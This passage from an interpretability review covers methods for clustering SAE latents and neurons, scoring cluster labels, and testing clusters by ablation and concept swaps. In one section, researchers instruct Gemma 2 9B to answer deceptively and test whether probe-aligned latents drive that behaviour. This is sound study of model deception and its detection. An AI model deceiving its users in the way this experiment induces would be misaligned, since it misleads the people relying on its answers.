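One approach clusters latents using only their directions in the decoder matrix. It compares directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters*, Team Steer used this measure to cluster SAE latents from GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions and leaves out isolated points as "noise". More than 90% of latents counted as noise in every layer of the Gemma model. In GPT-2 small, the best layer had about 35% of its latents in clusters.

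The clusters that did form are easy to interpret. One contains 17 latents for compass directions, and another contains latents for days of the week plus one for "Yesterday". A third has eleven latents whose individual machine-written labels include olive oil, sesame seed pie, spatial relationships and punctuation, while the cluster as a whole is labelled cooking. Team Steer see this as evidence that groups are easier to label than single latents. They may be right, but the cooking label could also hide one or two latents that do respond to punctuation.

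The compass cluster shows a more basic problem, since latents with similar directions can be related without being interchangeable. A model needs to distinguish those latents to answer whether Scotland is north or south of England. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, also gives a reason to doubt that a direction has a fixed meaning. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. Cosine similarity ignores strength, so it would treat the four scaled vectors as identical. Hewitt deliberately looked for such a vector, and the directions in an SAE may have more consistent meanings.

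Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom grouped latents that are active on the same tokens. They measured this with the Jaccard similarity:

J(i, j) = tokens on which both i and j are active / tokens on which at least one is active

If latent i is active on 100 tokens, latent j on 80, and both on 60, the similarity is 60/120 = 0.5. Dividing by the number of tokens on which at least one of the two is active stops latents that are active almost everywhere from scoring as similar to every other latent. The researchers linked every pair of latents and removed the weakest links until no connected group had more than 200 members. This left many latents unconnected. Groups were smaller and rarer in wider SAEs (the GPT-2 SAEs ranged from 768 to 49,152 latents), which suggests that latents are active together partly because they are coarse.

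One group of latents in Gemma 2 2B responds to the word "of" in phrases about quantity. A central latent is active in every case, and others respond to "one of", "some of" or "all of". For "many of", the "some" latent is stronger than the "all" latent, while for "almost all of", the "all" latent is stronger. The combination of active latents therefore represents the quantity, and labelling each latent separately would miss it.

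Grouping latents by direction can easily produce different clusters from grouping them by joint activity. For example, two latents for different spellings of a word might have similar directions but never be active on the same token. The number of latents left unclustered also depends on settings the researchers chose, so the high noise figures don't show that the unclustered latents are independent concepts.

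### Grouping by role: ADAG

Neither measure reflects how a latent affects the model's answer. Supernodes in attribution graphs are meant to capture this, but people have usually formed them by hand. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this step for graphs of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Its main test case is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", repeated for many cities.

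ADAG first traces which neurons matter for the five most likely next tokens on each prompt, and drops those below a small threshold. It then computes two profiles for each remaining neuron. The input attribution profile has one entry for each token i in the prompt:

attribution(i) = x(i) · ∂m/∂x(i)

Here x(i) is the token's vector, m is the neuron's activation, and the derivative estimates how much m would change with a small change in x(i). The output contribution profile has one entry for each candidate next token j:

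contribution(j) = m · ∂y(j)/∂m

where y(j) is the token's logit. A Texas neuron might have a large attribution from "Dallas", a positive contribution to "Austin" and a negative one to "Sacramento". For these derivatives, ADAG holds the attention patterns and the effects of the nonlinear functions at their values on the original prompt.

Human annotators usually look at the tokens on which a neuron is most active and the words its direction directly promotes. Arora and colleagues argue that this misses influence across longer distances. In a sample of neurons from every layer, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. More than half of the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at a token before the prediction's position.

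The next step is to compare every pair of neurons. For each prompt on which both appear, ADAG computes the cosine similarity of their attribution profiles and of their contribution profiles, and sets negative values to zero. Calling the results A and C, the similarity of the two neurons is

S = average over shared prompts of 2AC / (A + C)

The fraction is the harmonic mean of A and C, which is high only if both are high. Suppose two neurons respond to the same input words, so A = 0.9, but have different effects on the output, so C = 0.1. The ordinary mean is 0.5, but the harmonic mean is 0.18. If one neuron promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, C is zero and so is the harmonic mean. Two neurons that never appear on the same prompt get S = 0. If they share only one prompt, their similarity depends entirely on it, which seems risky for small datasets.

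ADAG then applies spectral clustering. It treats the neurons as points in a network, with S as the strength of each link, and forms the matrix

L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2)

where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix holding each neuron's total link strength. For k clusters, the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues give each neuron k coordinates, which place strongly linked neurons near each other. K-means on these coordinates produces the clusters. The researchers choose k by hand, and for the full capitals analysis they used 64.

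There was no agreed standard for a good supernode, so Arora and colleagues proposed three measures:

- Cohesion, by the silhouette score. If a neuron's average distance to its own cluster is a and to the nearest other cluster is b, its score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. The maximum is 1, and scores near 0 mean that clusters overlap.
- Balance, by the coefficient of variation of cluster sizes (their standard deviation divided by their mean). Lower is better.
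- Opposing effects, by the share of pairs within a cluster whose contributions have opposite signs on every output. Lower is better.

On the capitals task, they compared ADAG with k-means and Ward clustering, both applied to the two profiles joined end to end. Each cell gives the result for 16 clusters, then for 64.

| Method | Silhouette | Size variation | Opposing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | 0.07 / 0.19 | 0.34 / 0.39 | 0.1% / 0.0% |
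| K-means | −0.06 / 0.02 | 2.97 / 4.16 | 14.4% / 10.3% |
| Ward | −0.08 / −0.05 | 3.28 / 5.18 | 14.6% / 12.4% |

The differences in balance are large. With 16 clusters, a variation of 2.97 is roughly what you get if one cluster contains more than three quarters of the neurons and the others share the rest equally, and a cluster that large explains very little as a concept.

However, the harmonic mean accounts for only a small part of the gain. Replacing it with an ordinary mean and keeping everything else the same raised opposing pairs only to 1.3% and 0.5%, and the clusters stayed balanced. Spectral clustering on the joined profiles did even worse than k-means. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from comparing neurons prompt by prompt and from the normalisation in L. ADAG's silhouette scores are also low in absolute terms, so many neurons lie near a boundary and could have been assigned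 to a neighbouring cluster.

### Grouping by rules and by language models

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, group transcoder latents by explicit rules. A language model picks out the main concepts in a prompt and writes four or five related prompts, called probes, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The researchers measure each latent's activity on every probe and apply these rules in order, stopping at the first that fits:

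1. If the latent peaks on the same single word on at least 80% of probes, it is a detector for that word.
2. If it peaks on function words such as "is" or "the", and is in layer 7 or later, it is a "say X" latent, where X is a nearby content word.
3. If its activity is spread across the prompt, it represents a relationship.
4. If it peaks on several content words, it represents a broader concept.

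A supernode groups latents that have the same role and the same name, and excludes those that behave inconsistently across probes. The probes can correct a misleading first impression. For example, one latent peaked on "is" in the original Dallas prompt, but across the probes it peaked on various function words just before "capital", so it was placed in the "say capital" supernode.

For the Dallas prompt, the rules placed 458 of 1,182 latents in eight supernodes. About 53% of the influence from input to output ran through these latents. A human-made version had 21 latents in five supernodes and carried 30%. The automatic version used about 22 times as many latents, so its larger share is unsurprising.

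With these rules, anyone can check why a latent is in a group. But Birardi and Paulo tuned the thresholds on pilot examples and didn't test how much the groups change when the thresholds move. The list of function words is English, and they found that it doesn't carry over cleanly to French. The names come from words in the probes, so a latent for a concept missing from the probes will get the wrong name or none.

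Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to group the latents. The model first describes each latent, based on five texts that activate the latent and the words the latent promotes or suppresses. It then proposes groups for the 50 most influential latents, assigns the rest in batches, merges duplicate groups and removes irrelevant ones. The right level of detail depends on the prompt. For the Dallas question, neighbouring southern states might form one group while Texas keeps its own. Annotating a graph of 40 to 80 latents this way costs about five cents, and a graph of around 585 costs about 60 cents. A researcher can take one to two hours to annotate a graph fully.

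They tested the method on 100 two-step questions about capitals, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. It found a group for the intermediate step in 97. In two of the other three, the relevant latents were in the graph but the model had not grouped them, and in the third they were absent. The result is strong, but these questions are easy because GPT-5 mini is given the prompt and the likely answers, so it can infer that Texas, for example, should appear and look for it. On arithmetic, where the intermediate steps are less obvious, Patel and colleagues found the labels too coarse to capture the known structure. The method also ignores a latent's layer, its position in the prompt and its connections to other latents, which provide much of the information in an attribution graph.

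### Neurons or latents?

ADAG groups neurons, while the other two methods mainly use transcoder latents. ADAG relies on the finding of Arora and colleagues that circuits of neurons can be as sparse as circuits of SAE latents. Anthropic (2023) had argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, because many of them respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs.

In work from late 2026, Cammarata defends neurons more broadly. He recalls that a 2023 automated study at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The recent estimate is about 90%, with roughly another 7% having two related roles. Cammarata credits better tools and newer models for the difference. These numbers depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what counts as one thing, and Cammarata warns against relying on them too heavily.

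On this view, a neuron's apparently unrelated roles often extend an original one. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think the neuron's roles were an arbitrary mixture.

Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that promotes "John" both when the model has to name John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it has to say who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention John. A method that groups neurons by their activating texts would probably misplace this one, whereas ADAG's contribution profile would show its effect on both prompts. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it more reasonable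 to put neurons from different layers in one group.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons are usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour.

Neurons are difficult to group mainly because there are so many of them. By inneratom-ai's measure, even the largest Gemma 3 model needs 21.5% of its neurons on each token. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that nobody outside AI companies knows whether the results apply to commercial models with unpublished designs.

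Neurons have one clear advantage for testing an explanation, which is that they are part of the model itself, so ablating a neuron cluster doesn't depend on how well a separate dictionary reconstructs the model's activations. Latents may still give groups that are smaller and easier to name. Patel and colleagues also ran their method on neurons for the same 100 prompts, and this kind of direct comparison seems more useful than deciding in general which unit is right.

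### Scoring the labels

A label is useful if someone who knows only the label can predict how the group behaves. Researchers test this with two language models, an explainer and a simulator. The explainer receives examples of the group's activity on texts and writes a label. The simulator receives only the label and the texts, and predicts the activity. The score is the correlation r between predicted and actual activity, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

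ADAG does this twice for each cluster. For the input side, the simulator predicts how much each token contributes to activating the group. For the output side, it predicts how much the group promotes or suppresses each candidate next token. Arora and colleagues compared machine-written descriptions with those of a human expert for eight hand-made supernodes from the Dallas question:

| Description | Human | Machine |
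|---|---|---|
| Input side, average | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Output side, average | 0.648 | 0.812 |

Individual results vary around the averages. On the output side of the "state" group, the machine scored 0.810 and the human 0.477. On the input side of "say Austin", the human scored 0.665 and the machine 0.437. The comparison also favours the machine, because ADAG generated 20 descriptions and kept the one with the highest score. A person who could submit 20 attempts to the same simulator would probably score higher too.

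Even when a cluster's description scores well, the short label made from it can be inconsistent. The ADAG paper gives two different labels for several of its 64 clusters. For example, cluster 13 is "Oklahoma Tulsa" in one place and "Ohio Oklahoma" in another.

Patel and colleagues used recognition tests instead. Given a group's label, a language model had to pick the one latent out of ten that belonged to the group. It succeeded 66.6% of the time for human-made groups, about 81–83% for automatic groups of similar size, and 22.1% for random groups. In a second test, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activated a member of the group. It scored about 82% for both human-made and automatic groups, and 54.7% for random groups.

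The second result is more convincing because the first test has the model recognise latents by their written descriptions, which the automatic method had also used to form its groups. Human annotators also consider a latent's position in the graph, so they can form sensible groups whose descriptions are less alike.

### Why good labels and tight clusters don't establish cause

None of these scores comes from changing the model. A label with a perfect input score correctly describes when a group is active, but the model may not use that activity to produce its answer. A question about Dallas could activate neurons for several other states because it is a question about states. ADAG's capitals analysis contains many such clusters with clear geographical labels, and removing any one of them hardly changed the model's confidence in "Austin" in most cases.

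A cluster's tightness depends on the prompts as well as the model. All the questions in the capitals dataset use the same template, so two neurons that respond to "capital" will have similar profiles on it even if they behave differently on text about investment. A clustering algorithm such as k-means assigns every item to a cluster and will return the requested number of clusters whether or not the model has that many concepts.

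Output contributions are closer to causal evidence because they estimate how a neuron affects the answer. But ADAG computes them with attention and the nonlinear functions held fixed, so they can't show how later layers would respond to the changed inputs if someone removed the whole group. Those layers might compensate, as the backup name movers did in GPT-2 small.

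## Removing and changing a concept cluster

Ablating a concept cluster is harder than ablating a single part. A cluster's members can overlap with each other and with unrelated concepts, so removing the cluster can leave some of the concept behind or damage something else.

### Three ways to remove a cluster

Suppose the cluster is a set S of SAE latents, and h is the model's activation vector on some token. Latent i has strength f(i) on that token and direction d(i). The simplest removal subtracts everything the latents contribute:

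h′ = h − Σ f(i)·d(i), summed over all latents i in S

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Decodability is Not Causality*. It gives the same result as setting the latents to zero in the SAE, decoding, and adding back the part of h that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Without that last step, the intervention would change the model's computation even with every latent intact, because their SAE's reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.89 with the original activations.

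Subtraction removes only what the latents contribute on the current token, so it removes nothing when they are inactive. It leaves any part of the concept represented in other latents or in the unreconstructed part of the activation. The latents' directions also overlap with those of other latents, so subtraction slightly changes the values that later layers receive along those other directions.

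A cluster of whole activation vectors, such as a ConceptX cluster or a codebook entry, has no latents to add up. It does have a centre c, the average of its members, and one could subtract that:

h′ = h − c

Subtracting the cluster's centre, c, removes the same amount from every activation, however strongly the concept is present. It also removes whatever all activations have in common, which later layers may rely on as a constant. Subtracting the difference between c and the average of all activations preserves this common part, but still removes the same amount from every activation.

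The third option is to project the centre's direction out. With u = c/‖c‖, a vector of length 1,

h′ = h − (h·u)u

This sets the component of h along u to zero. The amount removed adjusts to each activation, but the edit also removes part of any other concept whose direction partly lines up with u.

A two-dimensional example shows the differences. Let latent 1 have direction (1, 0) and strength 2, and latent 2 have direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 5. Together they give h = (5, 4).

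| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Subtract latent 1's contribution | (3, 4) |
| Subtract a cluster centre of (4, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Project out latent 1's direction | (0, 4) |

The first result is exactly latent 2's contribution. Projection also removes 3 units that came from latent 2, and subtracting the centre leaves a vector that matches neither latent.

Garg and colleagues used projection to compare their codebook with other methods. For each text, they took the concept assigned to the most influential word, projected it out of the vector representing the whole text, and checked whether a separate classifier could still predict the right label. On film reviews with RoBERTa, the classifier's accuracy fell to 5.9% for codebook concepts and 62.7% for hierarchical clusters. They count the larger fall as the better result. But a review is either positive or negative, so a classifier with no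 information should be right about half the time. At 5.9% it is almost always wrong, which means that the projection made the text look like the opposite sentiment instead of only deleting the sentiment. This is spoofing in Li and Janson's sense. The test also measures what a classifier can predict from the activations instead of the model's own output.

### Removing in-context-learning latents together

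The clearest joint ablation of latents comes from Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They studied in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from the prompt itself, in Gemma 2 2B. There were four tasks:

- Copying: a sequence of random words appears twice, and the model must give the word that followed it the first time.
- Labelling: the prompt assigns labels to sets of trigger words, and the model must spot the triggers among distractors and give the right label.
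- Rules: the model completes rules about invented words, such as "Every storpist is a stopin".
- Translation: the model translates a word after seeing a few examples.

Each task had 50,000 prompts in 1,000 families, and the prompts in each family shared a template, a set of examples or a set of rules. The researchers kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, so the intact model's accuracy on them is 100%.

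They selected latents that were active at the final token on at least 90% of all prompts, and on at least 90% of the prompts in at least 90% of families. This rule favours latents associated with the task over those associated with particular words. It produced groups of 4 to 78 latents. They then set all the latents in each group to zero at the final token, while keeping the SAE's reconstruction error. For comparison, they ablated 20 control groups with the same number of latents and similar activation frequency and average activation strength.

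They repeated this for three types of SAE, which differ mainly in how each limits the number of active latents. Each cell gives the number of latents removed, the accuracy without them, and the average accuracy without the control latents.

| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 5: 95.7% / 98.3% | 5: 65.1% / 95.7% | 4: 64.3% / 95.8% |
| Labelling | 25: 76.5% / 93.4% | 9: 18.4% / 93.6% | 14: 19.9% / 94.7% |
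| Rules | 78: 71.3% / 94.4% | 22: 47.1% / 95.7% | 20: 17.9% / 92.1% |
| Translation | 27: 89.9% / 98.7% | 14: 72.9% / 98.2% | 16: 66.0% / 97.5% |

Removing the selected latents did more damage than removing the controls in all twelve cases. The effect was large for labelling with the TopK SAE, where removing 9 of about 65,000 latents cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing similarly active controls left it at 93.6%. The effect was much weaker for copying with the ReLU SAE, where removing the selected latents did 4.3 percentage points of damage, compared with 1.7 for the controls. The p-value for the copying result is still below 10⁻³⁰⁰, mostly because of the large number of prompts.

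It is less clear what the nine labelling latents do. For the TopK SAE, four of the five copying latents are also labelling latents, which gives an overlap of 0.40 (shared latents divided by all latents in either group). Hoang and colleagues take such overlaps as a sign of a small shared component for in-context learning. That seems plausible, but the latents could also do something more general that most text requires. The table gives the damage to each group's own task, but the damage to unrelated tasks would help to distinguish these explanations. Hoang and colleagues also warn that the result doesn't show that every latent in a group is necessary.

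Removing latents one at a time rarely changed the logits in a consistent direction across prompts. The effects were mostly scattered for the in-context latents, which makes sense because a latent that helps the model copy a word should affect whichever word the prompt contains. So a group of latents can be essential to a task even though amplifying it wouldn't promote any particular answer.

### The closure test on attention heads

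*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) tested whether groups of attention heads found by joint activity matter to the model. The same problem arises with heads as with latents, because heads that respond to the same input feature can be active together without sharing a function.

Xu recorded how sharply each attention head focused on each of 2,000 prompts, clustered heads whose focus rose and fell together, and picked one promising cluster per model and type of text. The closure test sets the outputs of the heads in that cluster to zero and compares the damage with the damage from zeroing five random control groups of the same size. A cluster passes if removing it raises the cross-entropy loss and lowers both accuracy and the logit of the correct token. At least one of these effects must also fall well outside the range of the controls, and at most one control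 may raise the loss as much.

The models were OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B, which are ordinary dense models, and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model has many alternative MLPs, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

| Model and text | Heads | Change in loss | Controls | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, random patterns | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 | Pass |
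| Pythia, random patterns | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 | Weak pass |
| OLMo, natural text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | Pass |
| Pythia, natural text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 | Pass |
| OLMoE, natural text | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 | Fail |

The four passes vary a lot in quality. OLMo got only 1% of the random-pattern prompts right before any ablation, so this test is weak evidence of how it completes patterns. On natural text, removing ten heads reduced OLMo's accuracy from 27.8% to 10.4%. But all ten heads are in the first two layers, while the protocol draws control heads from anywhere in the model, so the drop may be large because early layers are more sensitive. In the random-pattern tests, where Xu took the controls from the same layers as the cluster, the effect of removing the cluster was much closer to the effect of removing the controls.

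The Pythia result on natural text is odd, because the loss barely moved although the correct token's logit fell by 3.00. Xu's explanation is that later layers partly reconstruct what the heads contributed. There is a simpler possibility. The loss on a prompt is

loss = log Σ exp(z(j)) − z(t)

where z(t) is the logit of the correct token and the sum is over all tokens j. If z(t) falls by 3.00 and the loss rises by only 0.05, the first term must have fallen by 2.95. Most of the change is therefore a general lowering of the logits, and lowering every logit equally has no effect on the model's probabilities. Xu recommends the correct token's logit as the main measure, but this example suggests comparing it with other logits first. The fall in accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1% is better evidence that the nine heads matter.

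In OLMoE, clustering the heads on all the natural text at once produced clusters that had almost no agreement with a separate classification of heads by what they attend to. Xu suspected that prompts sent to different experts have different patterns of joint activity, so Xu sorted the prompts into four sets by their routing and clustered the heads within each. In one set, the agreement score rose to 0.191. Ten random splits of the prompts averaged 0.085, and none reached 0.191. The score was 3.05 standard deviations above the random average, so the structure was unlikely to be due to chance.

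Yet removing the chosen cluster of 22 heads lowered the loss by 0.65 on the prompts where Xu had found it, and by 1.25 on the other prompts. On the first set, the correct token's logit fell by 1.52, but accuracy hardly changed. Xu concludes that these heads mostly add noise. The failure is less surprising because the agreement score was not strong evidence about this cluster, since it was for the clustering as a whole and only 2 of the 22 heads had a recognised role. Xu also used only zero ablation, and a less disruptive replacement might have given a different result.

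Xu also applied the test to models partway through training. Early in Pythia's training, some heads already attended strongly to the previous token, as they would later, but removing them did no harm. In OLMo, some heads mattered for accuracy before they began attending to the first token. A clear attention pattern is therefore not a reliable sign that a head is useful.

### Swapping one concept for another

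Ablation can show that a model needs a cluster, but it may not reveal that the cluster's label is wrong. If removing the "Texas" cluster stops a model from answering "Austin", the cluster might represent Texas, state capitals or the general ability to answer questions. A swap test checks a more specific prediction by suppressing one concept's cluster, amplifying another's, and seeing whether the model gives the answer that belongs to the second concept.

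Birardi and Paulo swapped the supernodes that their probe prompts had produced in Gemma 2 2B. To turn a question about Indiana into one about Minnesota, they added −2 times the contributions of the Indiana latents, which more than cancelled them, and 20 times the contributions of the Minnesota latents. They let attention patterns change, and counted a swap as successful if the model's continuation contained the first piece of the new answer.

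They used two controls. The random control changes the same number of latents in each layer, drawn from outside all the relevant supernodes. The other control ranks latents by their influence in the attribution graph and takes them from the top until their combined influence equals that of the labelled supernodes. If changing the labelled supernodes worked only because they contain influential latents, this control should work about as well.

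| Questions | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random | Matched influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Company founders | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labels carry information that influence alone doesn't. The automatic groups also did about as well as those made by a human. With Dallas as the target and each of the other 49 states as the source, the automatic groups succeeded 40 times, compared with 38 when a human annotator made the target groups.

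The success rates, including the 72.8%, are generous, though, because they count a pair as a success if any setting worked. Each question has three kinds of supernode: the input (Dallas), the intermediate step (Texas) and the answer (Austin). Birardi and Paulo tried all seven combinations of the three and, when the default strength failed, searched for one that worked. Changing all three kinds at once worked best in only 15% of the state pairs. They also searched over strengths for the controls and counted the best of several attempts, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

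The strength of the evidence from a successful intervention also depends on which kind of supernode it changes. Amplifying latents that promote "Austin" tends to produce "Austin" whether or not the model represents Texas. A successful swap of only the intermediate step is much stronger evidence for two-step reasoning, because the model still has to compute the new capital.

Suppression was much less specific than redirection. In three of the four domains, the random groups suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did, even though they rarely produced the new one. Measuring only the loss of the original answer would have made the random groups look more effective.

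A good swap should also leave other facts unchanged. Hoang and colleagues describe a benchmark, RAVEL, that tests for this. For example, copying the country information from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris should change the country to Japan without changing other attributes of Paris, such as its language.

### Concept deletion and insertion curves

Research on image classifiers often tests a ranked list of concepts instead of a single cluster. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) does this with two curves. Concept deletion removes concepts from the activations in order of importance and records accuracy after each step. The score is the area above the accuracy curve, so a ranking scores well if accuracy falls quickly. Concept insertion starts from a blank activation vector and adds the concepts back, most important first, with better scores for faster recovery.

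For example, suppose an explanation has four concepts, and deleting them one by one takes accuracy from 100% to 40%, 20%, 10% and 0%. The area above the curve is 0.70. If a second explanation takes accuracy from 100% to 90%, 70%, 30% and 0%, the area is 0.40. Accuracy reaches 0% in both cases, but the first explanation ranks the important concepts at the top.

Their own method, FACE, finds concepts by factorising a matrix of activations A, with one row per image, into non-negative matrices: A ≈ UWᵀ. The columns of W are the concepts, and U gives the strength of each concept in each image. The older methods CRAFT and ICE also use such factorisations, but only try to reconstruct the activations. FACE minimises

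½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ·KL(h(A) ‖ h(UWᵀ))

where h is the rest of the classifier, with its outputs converted to probabilities, and λ sets how much weight the second term gets. That term penalises reconstructions that change the model's predictions. It can make a real difference, because a small error in the activations may be a large one for the classifier. On photos of trains, CRAFT's reconstructions preserved the right answer only 40% of the time.

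These are the insertion and deletion scores for a ResNet-34 classifier:

| Method | ImageNet | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.908 / 0.484 | 0.910 / 0.365 |
| CRAFT | 0.932 / 0.752 | 0.953 / 0.604 |
| FACE | 0.969 / 0.891 | 0.971 / 0.635 |

FACE does best on both measures, but on CelebA, a dataset of faces, it scores high only on insertion. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that this is because the classifier only has to choose between four attributes, such as black hair and blond hair. A few concepts are enough for the right answer, but when those are removed, the remaining ones are often enough too. The insertion curve tests sufficiency and the deletion curve tests necessity, and they can disagree for the same reasons as the keep-only and removal tests on circuits.

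### The case against deletion

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) argues that deletion scores are unreliable for two reasons. First, nobody knows exactly how to delete a concept. Setting it to zero may leave some of it in place or damage neighbouring concepts. Second, deletion can produce activations unlike any that occur in normal use, and a nonlinear model may respond to them unpredictably. A large drop in accuracy could then be caused by the unusual activations instead of the missing concept.

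Their alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), leaves the model alone. It uses the explanation to predict the model's output with a simple formula, the surrogate:

ŷ(i) = Σ α(i,k)·p(i,k), summed over all concepts k

Here ŷ(i) is the predicted logit for class i, p(i,k) is how strongly concept k is present, and α(i,k) is the concept's importance in the explanation. Kumar and Ahuja want the formula to be simple because it represents the mental arithmetic a reader would do to get from the concepts to the prediction. They then compare the predicted and actual outputs over all classes. One of their measures is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which ranges from 0 (a perfect match) to 1.

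SURF was tested on three explanations of known quality. A perfect explanation copied the weights of the classifier's last layer, a second had the right concepts but random importances, and a third was entirely random. SURF gave them errors of 0, 0.862 and 0.883. An earlier measure, from ICE, ignores importances, so it gave the second explanation a perfect score. In one version, another earlier measure, from ConceptSHAP, matched the model's top class 9% of the time for the perfect explanation and 97.6% for the random one, because it trains an extra network that can make up for bad concepts. These are serious flaws in the older measures, but SURF's own perfect score was guaranteed because the perfect explanation has exactly the form of SURF's formula.

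No existing method did well on object recognition when limited to five concepts per class. An SAE had the lowest error, at 0.195. CRAFT's error was 0.878 even though its surrogate matched the model's top class 90.6% of the time, so a surrogate can usually match the top class and still make large errors elsewhere.

The critique is a good reason to distrust deletion scores without controls, but SURF can't replace ablation for most purposes. It works only at the final layer, where the logits are a weighted sum of the activations. Kumar and Ahuja grant that it doesn't apply to intermediate layers, where researchers look for clusters like "Texas". A surrogate can also match a model's outputs without using the same mechanism. Matched controls, gentler replacement values and swaps reduce the problem of strange activations, but none eliminates it.

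### Do the latents that signal a concept also drive behaviour?

Researchers often choose the members of a cluster by how well they signal a concept, for example by training a probe and taking the latents it relies on. Tiwari and colleagues tested this approach on Gemma 2 9B, which they instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. A probe could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly. They ranked 16,384 SAE latents by how closely their directions aligned with the probe's, and again by how strongly small changes in them shifted the model's output toward "True" or "False". Only 22 latents were in the top 200 of both rankings.

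They then ablated groups of 16 latents. The probe shift is the relative change in the probe's reading.

| How they chose the latents | Answers flipped | Probe shift |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's reading (alignment and activity) | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Alignment with the probe only | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Sensitivity only | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

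The latents most aligned with the probe had a large effect on the probe and a small effect on the model. A weak intervention doesn't explain the small effect, because removing these latents took away 13.9% of the activation vector's length on average. Removing the latents high in both rankings took away 5.7% and flipped twice as many answers. The random control is weak, however, because Tiwari and colleagues matched it for size but not for activity, and most latents in a random sample are probably inactive.

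The first row shows that probes can help find causes. Those latents were also selected using the probe, but the selection considered how active each latent was as well as its direction. Intervening on them flipped almost as many answers as projecting out the probe's whole direction, which flipped 18.1%.

The flips also correct a tempting label. Someone might expect that removing "deception" latents would make the model honest. In one run of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. The latents seem to push the model towards "True", whatever the facts. (The imbalance is partly due to the starting point, since the model had answered "True" 710 times.)

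*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) explains why a latent can predict a model's output without affecting it. Suppose two latents always rise and fall together, but only the second affects later layers. A probe on the first latent will predict the output perfectly, but ablating that latent will not change the output. No amount of ordinary data can show which latent has the effect, because the two vary separately only when someone intervenes.

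Their preferred measure, intervention attribution, estimates an ablation's effect from the model's gradients. For a latent with strength f and direction d, it is

attribution = −E[f·(d·∇F)]

where F is the output measure, ∇F is its gradient with respect to the activations, and E is the average over prompts. (With several token positions, the terms for each position are added together.) The formula multiplies the model's sensitivity by the latent's strength and keeps the sign. Tiwari and colleagues' sensitivity ranking did neither, which probably explains why it did so poorly by itself.

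Guo and colleagues compared attribution with probes on four models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B. When an ablation had some effect, attribution predicted its direction correctly in 91–97% of cases, and the probes did so in 17–35%. The probes scored below 50% partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong, and they read only the final token, while many of the latents were active only at earlier tokens. On new prompts, groups chosen by attribution had larger effects than groups chosen by correlation or by probe weights, in every model and task compared. Attribution also did better than a more sophisticated statistical score on three of the four models.

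In one example, Gemma 2 9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that this statistical score ranked first barely changed the probability, while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose the example afterwards, but it shows that an important latent can lower the probability of the expected answer.

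Attribution is only an approximation. It was accurate for small changes and usually had the right sign for changes as large as a latent's maximum activity, but it was unreliable for most latents at five times that size. This is a problem for swap tests, which often use strong amplification. A method that selects latents for their effect will also pick some that have large effects because the model needs them for everything. An explanation in terms of a concept needs latents that both signal the concept and drive the behaviour, but the latents that best signal a concept often don't drive the behaviour, and those that do may not be specific to the concept.

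### Overlap within a group

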